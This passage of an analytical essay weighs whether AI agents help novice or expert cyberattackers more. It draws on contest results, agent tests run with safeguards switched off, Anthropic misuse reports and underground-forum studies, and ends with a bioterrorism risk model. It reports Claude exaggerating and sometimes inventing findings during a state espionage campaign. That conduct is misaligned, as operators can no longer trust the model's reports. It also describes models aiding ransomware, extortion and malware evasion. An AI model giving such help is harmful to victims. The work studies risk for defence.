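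In its press release, Hack The Box said that AI enabled 1.4 times as much output across all teams and up to 4.1 times as much among elite teams. These figures are really ratios of speed. For each challenge, the company took the median solving time among the teams that solved it, and compared the AI teams with the human-only teams. The share of challenges solved followed the opposite pattern:

| Teams compared | AI teams' speed advantage | AI teams' solve-rate advantage |
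|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Top 10% | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 4.1 times | 1.7 times |

Judged by what teams solved, NeuroGrid looks like skill-levelling. Judged by speed, it looks like an advantage for experts. Both columns have problems.

Hack The Box calculated the solve-rate figures by dividing the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaging the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is about twice that of the human-only teams.

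More than half of the human-only teams solved no challenges, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Much of the overall ratio of 3.2 may therefore reflect human-only teams that entered casually and soon gave up. Setting up an agent takes effort, so the AI teams were probably more committed from the start.

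These speed figures, like those from RAND's trial, leave out anyone who failed. Weak teams that would have failed without AI but finish slowly with it therefore make the AI group look slower. This could be why Hack The Box found that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, though it also says that they often got stuck in unproductive loops. The overall figure of 1.4 is also in doubt, because Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all teams that solved challenges.

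The rankings also don't measure baseline skill, because a team's final position already reflects any help from AI. Hack The Box calls its tiers "early career", "mid career" and "elite", but it sorted teams by their contest results. If it ranked all the teams together, those in the top 5% had similar scores by definition, which would narrow the gap between the two groups however much AI helped. If it ranked the groups separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams.

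The results by difficulty are less open to this objection. The AI teams' relative advantage was 2.4 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.9 on medium ones and fell to 3.0 on hard ones. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, including three that no AI team solved, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box concludes that employers should invest in training people to direct AI, but it sells training and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, the best human-only team's perfect score shows that some experts were ahead of the agents in late 2025.

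### People and agents using the same models

NeuroGrid could not show how well the agents would have done without their human supervisors. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted people with agents working alone at a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. Forty-one competitors were given an AI assistant that ran on Claude models, and four agent programs attempted the same challenges alone with the same models.

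The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It needed about four hours and $95 of computing. Its score overstates what a typical agent could do, because it was the best of 12 combinations of program and model and had up to three attempts at each challenge. The comparison still suggests that many people made poor use of the models they had.

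Users with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for less expert users. The less expert users also accounted for 91% of the refusals, often because they worded requests badly. Some repeatedly asked the assistant to solve the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time. On hard challenges, people with little hacking knowledge got stuck on a wrong idea, while stronger players told the model what they had noticed and which approaches seemed promising.

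Among participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of expertise solved at most one challenge. These percentages do not match the paper's table of participants, perhaps because some people had no individual score, so they are only a rough guide. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so their measure partly reflects hacking skill.

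Even the experts seldom acted as a check on the model. Users took a median of 23 seconds to send back the result of a command the model had suggested, and they rejected fewer than 1% of commands. If people mostly pass commands and results between the model and the computer, an agent that can use the computer itself will do the same work faster.

### RAND's test of agents on the same attacks

Sperisen and colleagues tested this in RAND's June 2026 follow-up to its human trial. They gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can write and run code on the user's computer. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

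| | Human trial | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| AI used | Chatbots available in August 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who carried out the attack | Novices and technical participants | The agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agents solved all of them |
| Cost of the AI | | Under $20 for all the challenges together |

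The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking into their prompts and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code.

The two RAND studies are compatible. In the trial, a participant had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out, describe what happened and keep going after setbacks. The agent did all of this itself. It also used newer models, so comparing the studies cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the models and how much from letting them work alone. The university contest suggests that working alone matters a good deal, since its agents beat most of the human teams that had the same models.

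No novices took part in the agent test, so the conclusion about them is inferred from how simple the prompts were. A real novice might install the program wrongly or not notice that it had stalled. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation still deters some people, but expect this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Some of the low costs may therefore depend on work done in an earlier run.

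### How much the operator has to know

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview, a stronger model, to find a serious flaw overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). This anecdote doesn't establish a success rate, and engineers at an AI company are closer to RAND's technical participants than to its novices. For its larger searches, Anthropic used a prompt that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability, but its researchers had also written software to divide up the work and filter the results.

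The same document shows that a model's success depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A novice with Opus 4.6 in early 2026 could therefore probably have completed RAND's attacks but would almost certainly have failed to produce a working Firefox exploit. Mythos Preview removed much of that difficulty a few months later.

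The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack whole simulated networks without help. One of these tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50,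 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Nobody had to guide these models once they had started. But AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An ordinary user attacking a real company would have none of these advantages.

### What still differs between people

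In all these tests, somebody else had chosen the target. A real attacker has to decide whom to attack and what to look for, and expertise still helps with both. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models do best on widely used software, which resembles their training data, and are probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. SC Media described a comparison of earlier agents in which one agent worked for an hour without finding a weakness that a human analyst found in about five minutes, because the human was quicker to change approach.

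AI may also help experts by letting them attack more often. *Offense at Scale*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, argues that small firms have been safe from expert attackers mainly because there are few such attackers and they have more valuable targets. If AI takes over the slow specialist steps, the same expert can attack many more firms, even while directing each operation. An expert who went from 5 attacks a year to 50 would add as much expected harm as nine new attackers of the same ability making 5 attacks a year each, and a test that measured only success per attempt would miss this increase.

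Judging an agent's output takes less skill than it used to, at least for some tasks. In Anthropic's searches, other software could automatically confirm that a flaw was real. Professional reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases, and were within one level of it in 98%. On other tasks, a user's inexperience still affects the results. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner whose agents broke into 14 companies but who left major gaps in the work.

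Two people with the same skill and budget may also get different help from AI, because OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Open-weight models weaken such controls because anyone can download them, run them privately and remove the safeguards. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models matched the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap held, controls on access would give defenders about half a year. AISI cautions that the open models may not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

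The clearest remaining weakness of AI agents is in staying undetected. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, barely above the previous model's 51%. Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google has seen a similar weakness in real attacks, where automated tools traded stealth for speed and left easily noticed traces. An expert might know when to slow an agent down or which traces to remove.

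### Spending money in place of skill

A person who can't guide an agent well can pay for more attempts. Irregular measures the price of this as cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is on average:

cost per success = c / p

Suppose an expert's attempts succeed half the time and a novice's 5% of the time. If an attempt takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour, a success costs the expert $10,000 on average and the novice $100,000. If an agent makes the attempt for $10 and the success rates stay the same, a success costs the expert $20 and the novice $200. The novice still pays ten times as much per success, but the difference is now only $180.

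About $10 is a realistic price for one attempt by an AI agent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that average and a maximum below $60, even with budgets much larger than testers usually allow. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for some of the hardest. On *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the security company Wiz, agents used $0.77 and 4.3 minutes per solved task. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 42% of that benchmark's tasks with one agent program and 59% with another, so choosing the right program can also make up for some lack of skill.

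Cheaper models reduce the price further. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, and if a model always stalls at the same step, p is zero and more attempts will not help.

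Money can also pay for longer attempts. AISI found that each doubling of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and that users pay for) raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. At that rate, reaching 60% would take nearly fifty times as many tokens as reaching 30%, so the returns diminish quickly.

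This kind of spending has only recently become an option. In a 30-challenge contest in June 2025, Anthropic found that Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. AISI found that models from around November 2025 onwards made much better use of large budgets.

Published costs can mislead if they cover only successful attempts. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost under $50. But Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. Someone with $50 could have paid for two or three average runs, with roughly a 0.3% chance that one of them would find the flaw. An expert who knew which tenth of the program to search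 could have reduced the cost to about $2,000.

Failed attempts may also alert the target. If each failure had a 10% chance of doing so, an attacker who failed 19 times before succeeding would go unnoticed only 14% of the time. A criminal who will take money from any company can move on to another victim after each failure, but someone targeting a particular hospital can't. Money is therefore a better substitute for skill in indiscriminate crime than in targeted attacks.

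### Expert advantage first, skill-levelling later

An agent can widen or narrow the gap between experts and novices, depending on how close it is to doing the task alone. In this hypothetical example, expert guidance always multiplies the agent's odds of success by nine, and novice guidance adds nothing.

| Agent with a novice | Agent with an expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7 points |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points |
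| 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 point |

As the model improves, the percentage-point gap between the expert's and the novice's success rates first widens and then almost disappears, even though the expert's guidance stays equally good. The expert's success rate starts at about eight times the novice's, and this ratio falls at every step until the two rates are almost equal.

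The competitions and agent tests fit this sequence, with different tasks at different stages. RAND's challenges had reached the bottom of the table by April 2026, while writing browser exploits with Opus 4.6 was still above the top row. The hardest NeuroGrid challenges were in between in late 2025. So the results favour an expert advantage followed by skill-levelling, with the shift happening at different times for different tasks. The evidence for this order is indirect because it comes from comparing separate tests. A direct test would give the same 2026 agents to novices and experts and compare both groups with people working without AI.

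The sequence may also stop partway for some tasks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while its score for evasion rose by one point. Novices could therefore catch up with experts at breaking into networks well before they catch up at avoiding detection.

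## Recorded misuse by unskilled and skilled attackers

Unlike tests set by researchers, records of real attacks show what criminals and spies chose to do with AI, and they could in principle show which kind of added harm is happening. If AI is enabling new people to attack, there should be more distinct attackers and more first-time offenders among them. If the same people are attacking more, each of them should have more victims. If AI is extending what the most capable groups can do, they should be carrying out attacks that nobody managed before. Some of the most detailed records come from Anthropic, which can read what attackers asked its models to do.

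### Offenders who depended on AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal based in Britain who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. From at least January 2025, the seller advertised packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller used Claude to develop the encryption and the features that helped the program get past security software. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built or repaired these parts alone, because the seller seemed to need help with every difficult step. The report gives no figures for sales or victims.

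The seller's customers needed neither programming skill nor an AI account. One person with a chatbot could therefore enable many others to carry out attacks, and none of those buyers would appear in an AI company's records. But ransomware kits were on sale long before chatbots, so the number of people who gained the ability to attack depends on how many of the buyers would have bought a kit from someone else anyway.

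The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities, earning money for the state. According to Anthropic, they seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help. In examples that Anthropic reconstructed, they asked how to check whether a programming language was installed and what an emoticon meant. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could deploy. The case clearly illustrates how AI could increase the number of such workers, but Anthropic did not report how many there were before and after they began using AI.

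In both cases, Anthropic inferred low skill from heavy use of AI, which is risky because skilled people also give AI work they could do themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood Windows internals well but still relied on Claude to write the code. Stronger evidence of low skill would be a failed attempt before the person had AI, or a project that stopped when the model refused to help.

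### Skilled attackers who needed fewer people

Another criminal described in the August report used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote the ransom notes.

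Anthropic presented the case as a sign that AI is lowering the barrier to sophisticated cybercrime. But the criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests they already knew how to carry out such attacks. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one sophisticated person could now do what might once have taken a team of such people. On that reading, AI helped a skilled attacker reach more victims.

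*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes even more skilled attackers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it described as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

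In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If each four-hour job needed ten minutes of review, one operator could in theory run 24 jobs at once. The real number would be lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, and people had to check its claims.

The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools and wrote its own code mostly to connect them to Claude. Anthropic inferred that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. But a state-sponsored group ran this campaign, so it is better evidence that AI saves skilled attackers labour than that it enables less experienced ones.

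### The main cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further and states that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarised this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Four of the report's cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, are the most useful for judging that claim.

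| Attacker | Evidence about skill | What AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking political activist | Worked alone, but had a custom scanning tool | Directed other agents, helped to develop an exploit and built a search engine for stolen personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | The group was known for large thefts, but one affiliate left their own servers exposed | Looked for exposed passwords and keys, explored networks and extracted data | In one theft, over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
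| A Chinese-speaking team | Two members were computing undergraduates | Searched for software flaws around the clock and wrote exploits | About 50 targets, and over a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
| Russian-speaking spies | Methods and targets matched those of a known state group | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from one government body |

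The activist is the most likely example of someone who could carry out the attack only with AI's help. Anthropic introduces the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into a serious threat, but does not establish what the activist could have done without it. The beginner described earlier, whose agents broke into 14 companies, may be another example.

The students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They were not novices in the sense used here, and seem to have been either just below the skill threshold or already above it. According to CyberScoop's summary, two undergraduates ran the exploit operation, whereas Anthropic describes them as two of the operators.

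The ShinyHunters affiliates fit the second pattern, in which existing criminals carry out more attacks. So does a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel booking systems. The group found one method that worked against an AI company and tried it on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, which it failed to do.

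The Russian-speaking spies come closest to using AI to exceed what skilled attackers could already do. When security software detected their malware, AI agents modified and retested it until it went undetected. Agents alone have been weak at evasion in tests, so it looks like experts built a system to compensate for that weakness. Anthropic says that such attackers can now outpace defenders "at least in theory". It also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and that AI had mainly changed the cost of attacking.

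Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they are not typical. They show that each kind of attacker exists, but not how common each kind is.

### A larger sample of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

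The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so accounted for about 8% of its variation. A better marker of high risk was whether the person used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which only 54 accounts did. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and middling skill use AI in live attacks, whereas before they had used it mostly to prepare.

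The sample behind that last observation may not be representative, so it isn't direct evidence of a widening pool. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The share of accounts that are medium risk or higher can also rise without an increase in their number. It would rise from 33% to 56%, for example, if there were 100 such accounts out of 300 in the first half of a year and 100 out of 179 in the second.

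Selection could also have made the correlation between skill and danger look weaker than it is. If Anthropic noticed accounts only when the user was clearly skilled or the request was clearly dangerous, the sample would be missing unskilled people with fairly harmless requests.

### What novices say on criminal forums

Security companies often claim that AI helps novice attackers most. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* (Communications of the ACM), Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security argues that novices gain the bigger advantage because they start from nothing. Discussions among offenders are one way to test this claim.

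*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the most thorough study so far, found that low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. The researchers collected 97,895 AI-related threads that began on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and read about 3,200 closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The people who did benefit mostly had some programming skill already, and they used AI for ordinary coding that they would otherwise have done with the help of web searches.

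Forum members gave the same explanation. One wrote that a user without a basic grasp of code would not know which part had broken and would struggle even to ask a chatbot to fix it. Products sold as criminal chatbots attracted many requests for free access but no significant reports of success. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. Ways around the safeguards of mainstream models usually stopped working within a week or so, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hold novices back.

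AI made more difference in activities that criminals had already automated, such as romance scams, fake social media accounts and websites built to collect advertising money. These need little technical skill, and some were already becoming less profitable because so many people were doing them.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026. From January, forum members widely adopted Claude for general programming, but newcomers still complained they could not get useful results without expertise. Others announced they had finished a project with AI, then complained they could not make money from it. The researchers found no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

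In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, one of the forums where the ransomware seller advertised. They searched about 373,000 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026 for AI terms. Mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, to 29 a month, but still made up only 0.3% of all content.

| Community's role in fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of its content |
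|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen payment data | 96 | 0.09% |
| False identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities that share knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with AI making up only about 1% of discussion even in the hacking community. The near absence of AI from discussions of bank fraud and money laundering is more informative, because criminals have to get through those stages to profit. However, mentions of AI can understate or overstate its actual use, and the study did not measure the users' skill.

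### How the companies and the forums can both be right

The forum research contradicts the claim that AI is helping novices in general, but not the individual cases. Anthropic reports that some people with little apparent skill have carried out serious attacks, while Hughes and colleagues report that such success is not common or visible in open forums. Both can be true if a few people succeed and most fail.

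Even a few newly effective attackers could matter for expected harm. The nine Dread communities had 50,761 user accounts. If one account holder in a thousand became as effective as the French-speaking activist, about 50 people would break into roughly 700 organisations, and a study of what typical members discuss would barely show the change.

Hughes and colleagues reply that people on these forums who find a reliable method usually sell it, or at least boast about it, and the researchers found no trade in AI services for running attacks. This is good evidence against a large hidden change up to mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about political activists, who may not want customers, and about criminals who use private groups.

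The forum researchers could see that someone was selling ransomware, but they could not tell that Claude had written it unless the seller said so. Anthropic could see Claude write the code, but could see little of how much the rest of the market was changing. Hughes and colleagues add that companies and the security press have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They cite a rebuttal of Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, which pointed to a high failure rate.

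Both records also end before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, which have extra safeguards. The records therefore provide little evidence of what novices could do with the agents of late 2026.

### Skill, ability and scale

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill (what a person knows how to do) from ability (what they can get done). He argues that the two were nearly the same for most of history, until computers separated them. Hackers in the 1990s had to understand the systems they attacked. Ready-made tools then let "script kiddies" attack without that understanding, which increased the number of potential attackers. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap much faster.

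He also argues that years in a profession give people a moral code along with the skill, which is why doctors rarely poison people and bridge engineers rarely destroy bridges, though they know how. People who get the ability without the training don't get that moral influence. Amodei similarly argues that ability and motive rarely coincide, but his argument rests more on discipline and careers than on morals.

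Schneier's history complicates the claim that AI is now widening the pool of attackers. If ready-made tools already let people carry out attacks without much skill, a novice with AI should be compared with a novice who has those tools. Hughes and colleagues found that many novices preferred the tools, so AI may add little to ordinary cybercrime, even though novices can do far more than their own skill would allow. AI could add much more to attacks that no ready-made tool can carry out.

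A reader replied on Schneier's site that the problem is scale rather than skill, because an attacker can take over a huge number of badly protected devices, whoever writes the software. The forum research partly supports this. Hughes and colleagues found that technical skill was already of marginal importance to most cybercrime, and that criminals struggled more with administration, finding customers and avoiding detection as they grew. Anthropic's 2026 cases also show a clearer change in scale than in skill, with small groups handling dozens of victims.

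In the formula for expected harm, skill mainly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds, and scale affects the number of attempts. AI can raise both the chance and the number, so the two views are compatible. But increasing scale adds the most harm when attackers already succeed often, while lowering the skill required adds the most when many people are willing to attack but unable to.

Another reader objected that a defence which stops one script kiddie stops them all. Suppose a tool works against 5% of 100,000 companies and each attacker has time for 20 victims a year. The first 250 attackers could hit all 5,000 vulnerable companies within a year, and further attackers would add no new victims. AI agents weaken this objection because they can change their approach when a defence stops them, so a company that blocks one attempt may not block the next.

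Schneier doubts that safeguards will work for long, because he considers open models as good as the leading ones. Other evidence suggests that he overstates how good they are, since forum members found open models slower and much less useful, and the open models lagged behind in AISI's tests. Schneier also reports a joint statement by the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, which warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months. However, the agencies' advice to organisations was largely what experts had recommended for years.

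### What incident records leave out

Careful attackers are probably underrepresented in AI companies' records of misuse, because a company can observe only its own users and can't always tell who they are or what they are doing. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. The Chinese espionage group split its work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider.

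Investigators who start from the victim have the opposite problem, since they can see the attack but usually not the attacker's conversation with the model. Good code might come from an expert, from AI or from both. Anthropic argues that the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who was behind it. If so, analysts can no longer compare attackers' skill before and after AI by looking at their attacks.

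Official crime figures also don't show whether offenders were new to crime or could have done the same without AI. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The count is also uncertain, because victims may not realise that a caller's voice was fake, or may blame AI for an ordinary scam.

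The most serious gap in these records, as in older records of attacks, is that they leave out failed attempts. If ten people like the activist tried to attack with AI and only the activist made any progress, AI is much more dangerous than if ten thousand tried and only the activist did.

### Data that would show the pool widening

The most direct evidence would be a rise in the number of first-time offenders who succeed, measured with the same detection methods each year. AI companies could publish how many distinct attackers they found at each skill level, including those who gave up, and how hard the companies looked for them. Checking old accounts with new detection tools would help distinguish a real increase from one caused by better detection.

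Companies could also compare their lists of banned attackers to estimate how many they miss. Suppose one company bans 500 attackers, another bans 400, and 50 people appear on both lists. The second company has caught a tenth of the people on the first list. If it catches the same share of all attackers, there are about 4,000 in total. The method assumes that attackers use both services and that a ban by one company doesn't make a ban by the other more or less likely. Skilled attackers who evade both would make the estimate too low, so the companies would need to calculate it separately for each skill level.

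Decoy computers, which security researchers set up to attract attackers, record failed attempts as well as successful ones. They could show whether attempts are becoming more numerous, more varied or more successful, but they can't show who made them.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for abusive AI-generated images as a sign of how well safeguards are working. Prices on criminal markets could provide similar evidence about malware. If AI enabled many more people to write it, the price should fall and the number of sellers should rise. Forum members have reported falling prices for software work since January 2026, but much of that work is ordinary freelance programming.

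Evidence about individual offenders would be the hardest to get and the most informative. Computers seized by police may hold both a person's conversations with AI and traces of attacks they tried before using it. A series of cases in which offenders repeatedly failed at an attack and then succeeded at it with AI would be much stronger evidence that AI is widening the pool of capable attackers than another case of a skilled criminal using it to reach more victims.

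## Risk models and expert forecasts that separate attackers by skill

No trial or incident record shows how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack or how much damage each would do, so any estimate of expected harm relies on judgement. Righetti's model of bioterrorism is open about these judgements. It treats biology PhDs, people with STEM bachelor's degrees and everyone else separately, from the number of people in each group to the rate at which they attempt attacks, so it can be used to work out which groups would carry out the extra attacks that AI enables.

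### Eleven times as many able people, seven times the risk

Righetti asks what would follow if AI passed two hypothetical tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza in three months. In the second, similar people use AI to write attack plans, and judges appointed by the US national security community give the plans an average of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

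The first test is demanding. Righetti puts the graduates' success rate without AI at 1%, so a rise to 11% would be an elevenfold relative uplift. The range for the 2025 laboratory trial of beginners went up to only 2.62-fold. The imagined trial would also be rather small. If its 100 participants were split evenly and the true success rates were 1% and 11%, it would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in three.

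Another scenario adds a third test, in which experts design a virus that most of the judges expect to be as bad as COVID-19. The table gives the median result of Righetti's simulations for each scenario, with 90% ranges. An epidemic here means an attack that kills at least 10,000 people.

| | No AI help | First two tests passed | All three passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
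| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

When the first two tests are passed, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The chance rises less because most of the people who gain the ability are novices, and Righetti assumes that novices attempt such attacks less often than PhDs.

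### Whose attacks AI would add

Righetti gives results by group only for the case without AI. The next table covers both cases by multiplying the point estimates, using operational success rates of 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups. Without AI, Righetti's simulations give a larger number of able novices than the table does (100,000 with STEM bachelor's degrees and 49,000 others), but PhDs' share of the attacks is similar, at about 70%.

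| | PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| Able people without AI | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| Able people with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,131,000 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years without AI | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years with AI | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 | 56.4 |
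| Share of attacks without AI | 76% | 20% | 3% | |
| Share of attacks with AI | 21% | 61% | 18% | |

AI doubles the PhDs' success rate, raising it by 20 percentage points. This is the largest absolute uplift of the three groups but the smallest relative uplift. PhDs account for only 12% of the added attacks, so their share of attacks falls from about three-quarters to about a fifth.

The hypothetical trial provides only the figure for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. Righetti assumes the other two, reasoning that an AI able to teach a graduate would probably also help a PhD, though by a smaller factor. The 1% for everyone else is also a guess, and because it applies to 200 million people, it accounts for nearly half of the people who gain the ability.

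Righetti doubles the attempt rates in both non-PhD groups, which accounts for nearly half of the rise. Without the doubling, the yearly chance of an epidemic in this calculation would have reached about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Doubling the rates without making anyone more able would have raised the chance only from 0.15% to 0.19%. The doubling has a larger effect in the full calculation because it applies to a million newly able people.

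Righetti's own tests of single inputs show the same interaction. Raising only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings them above 100,000.

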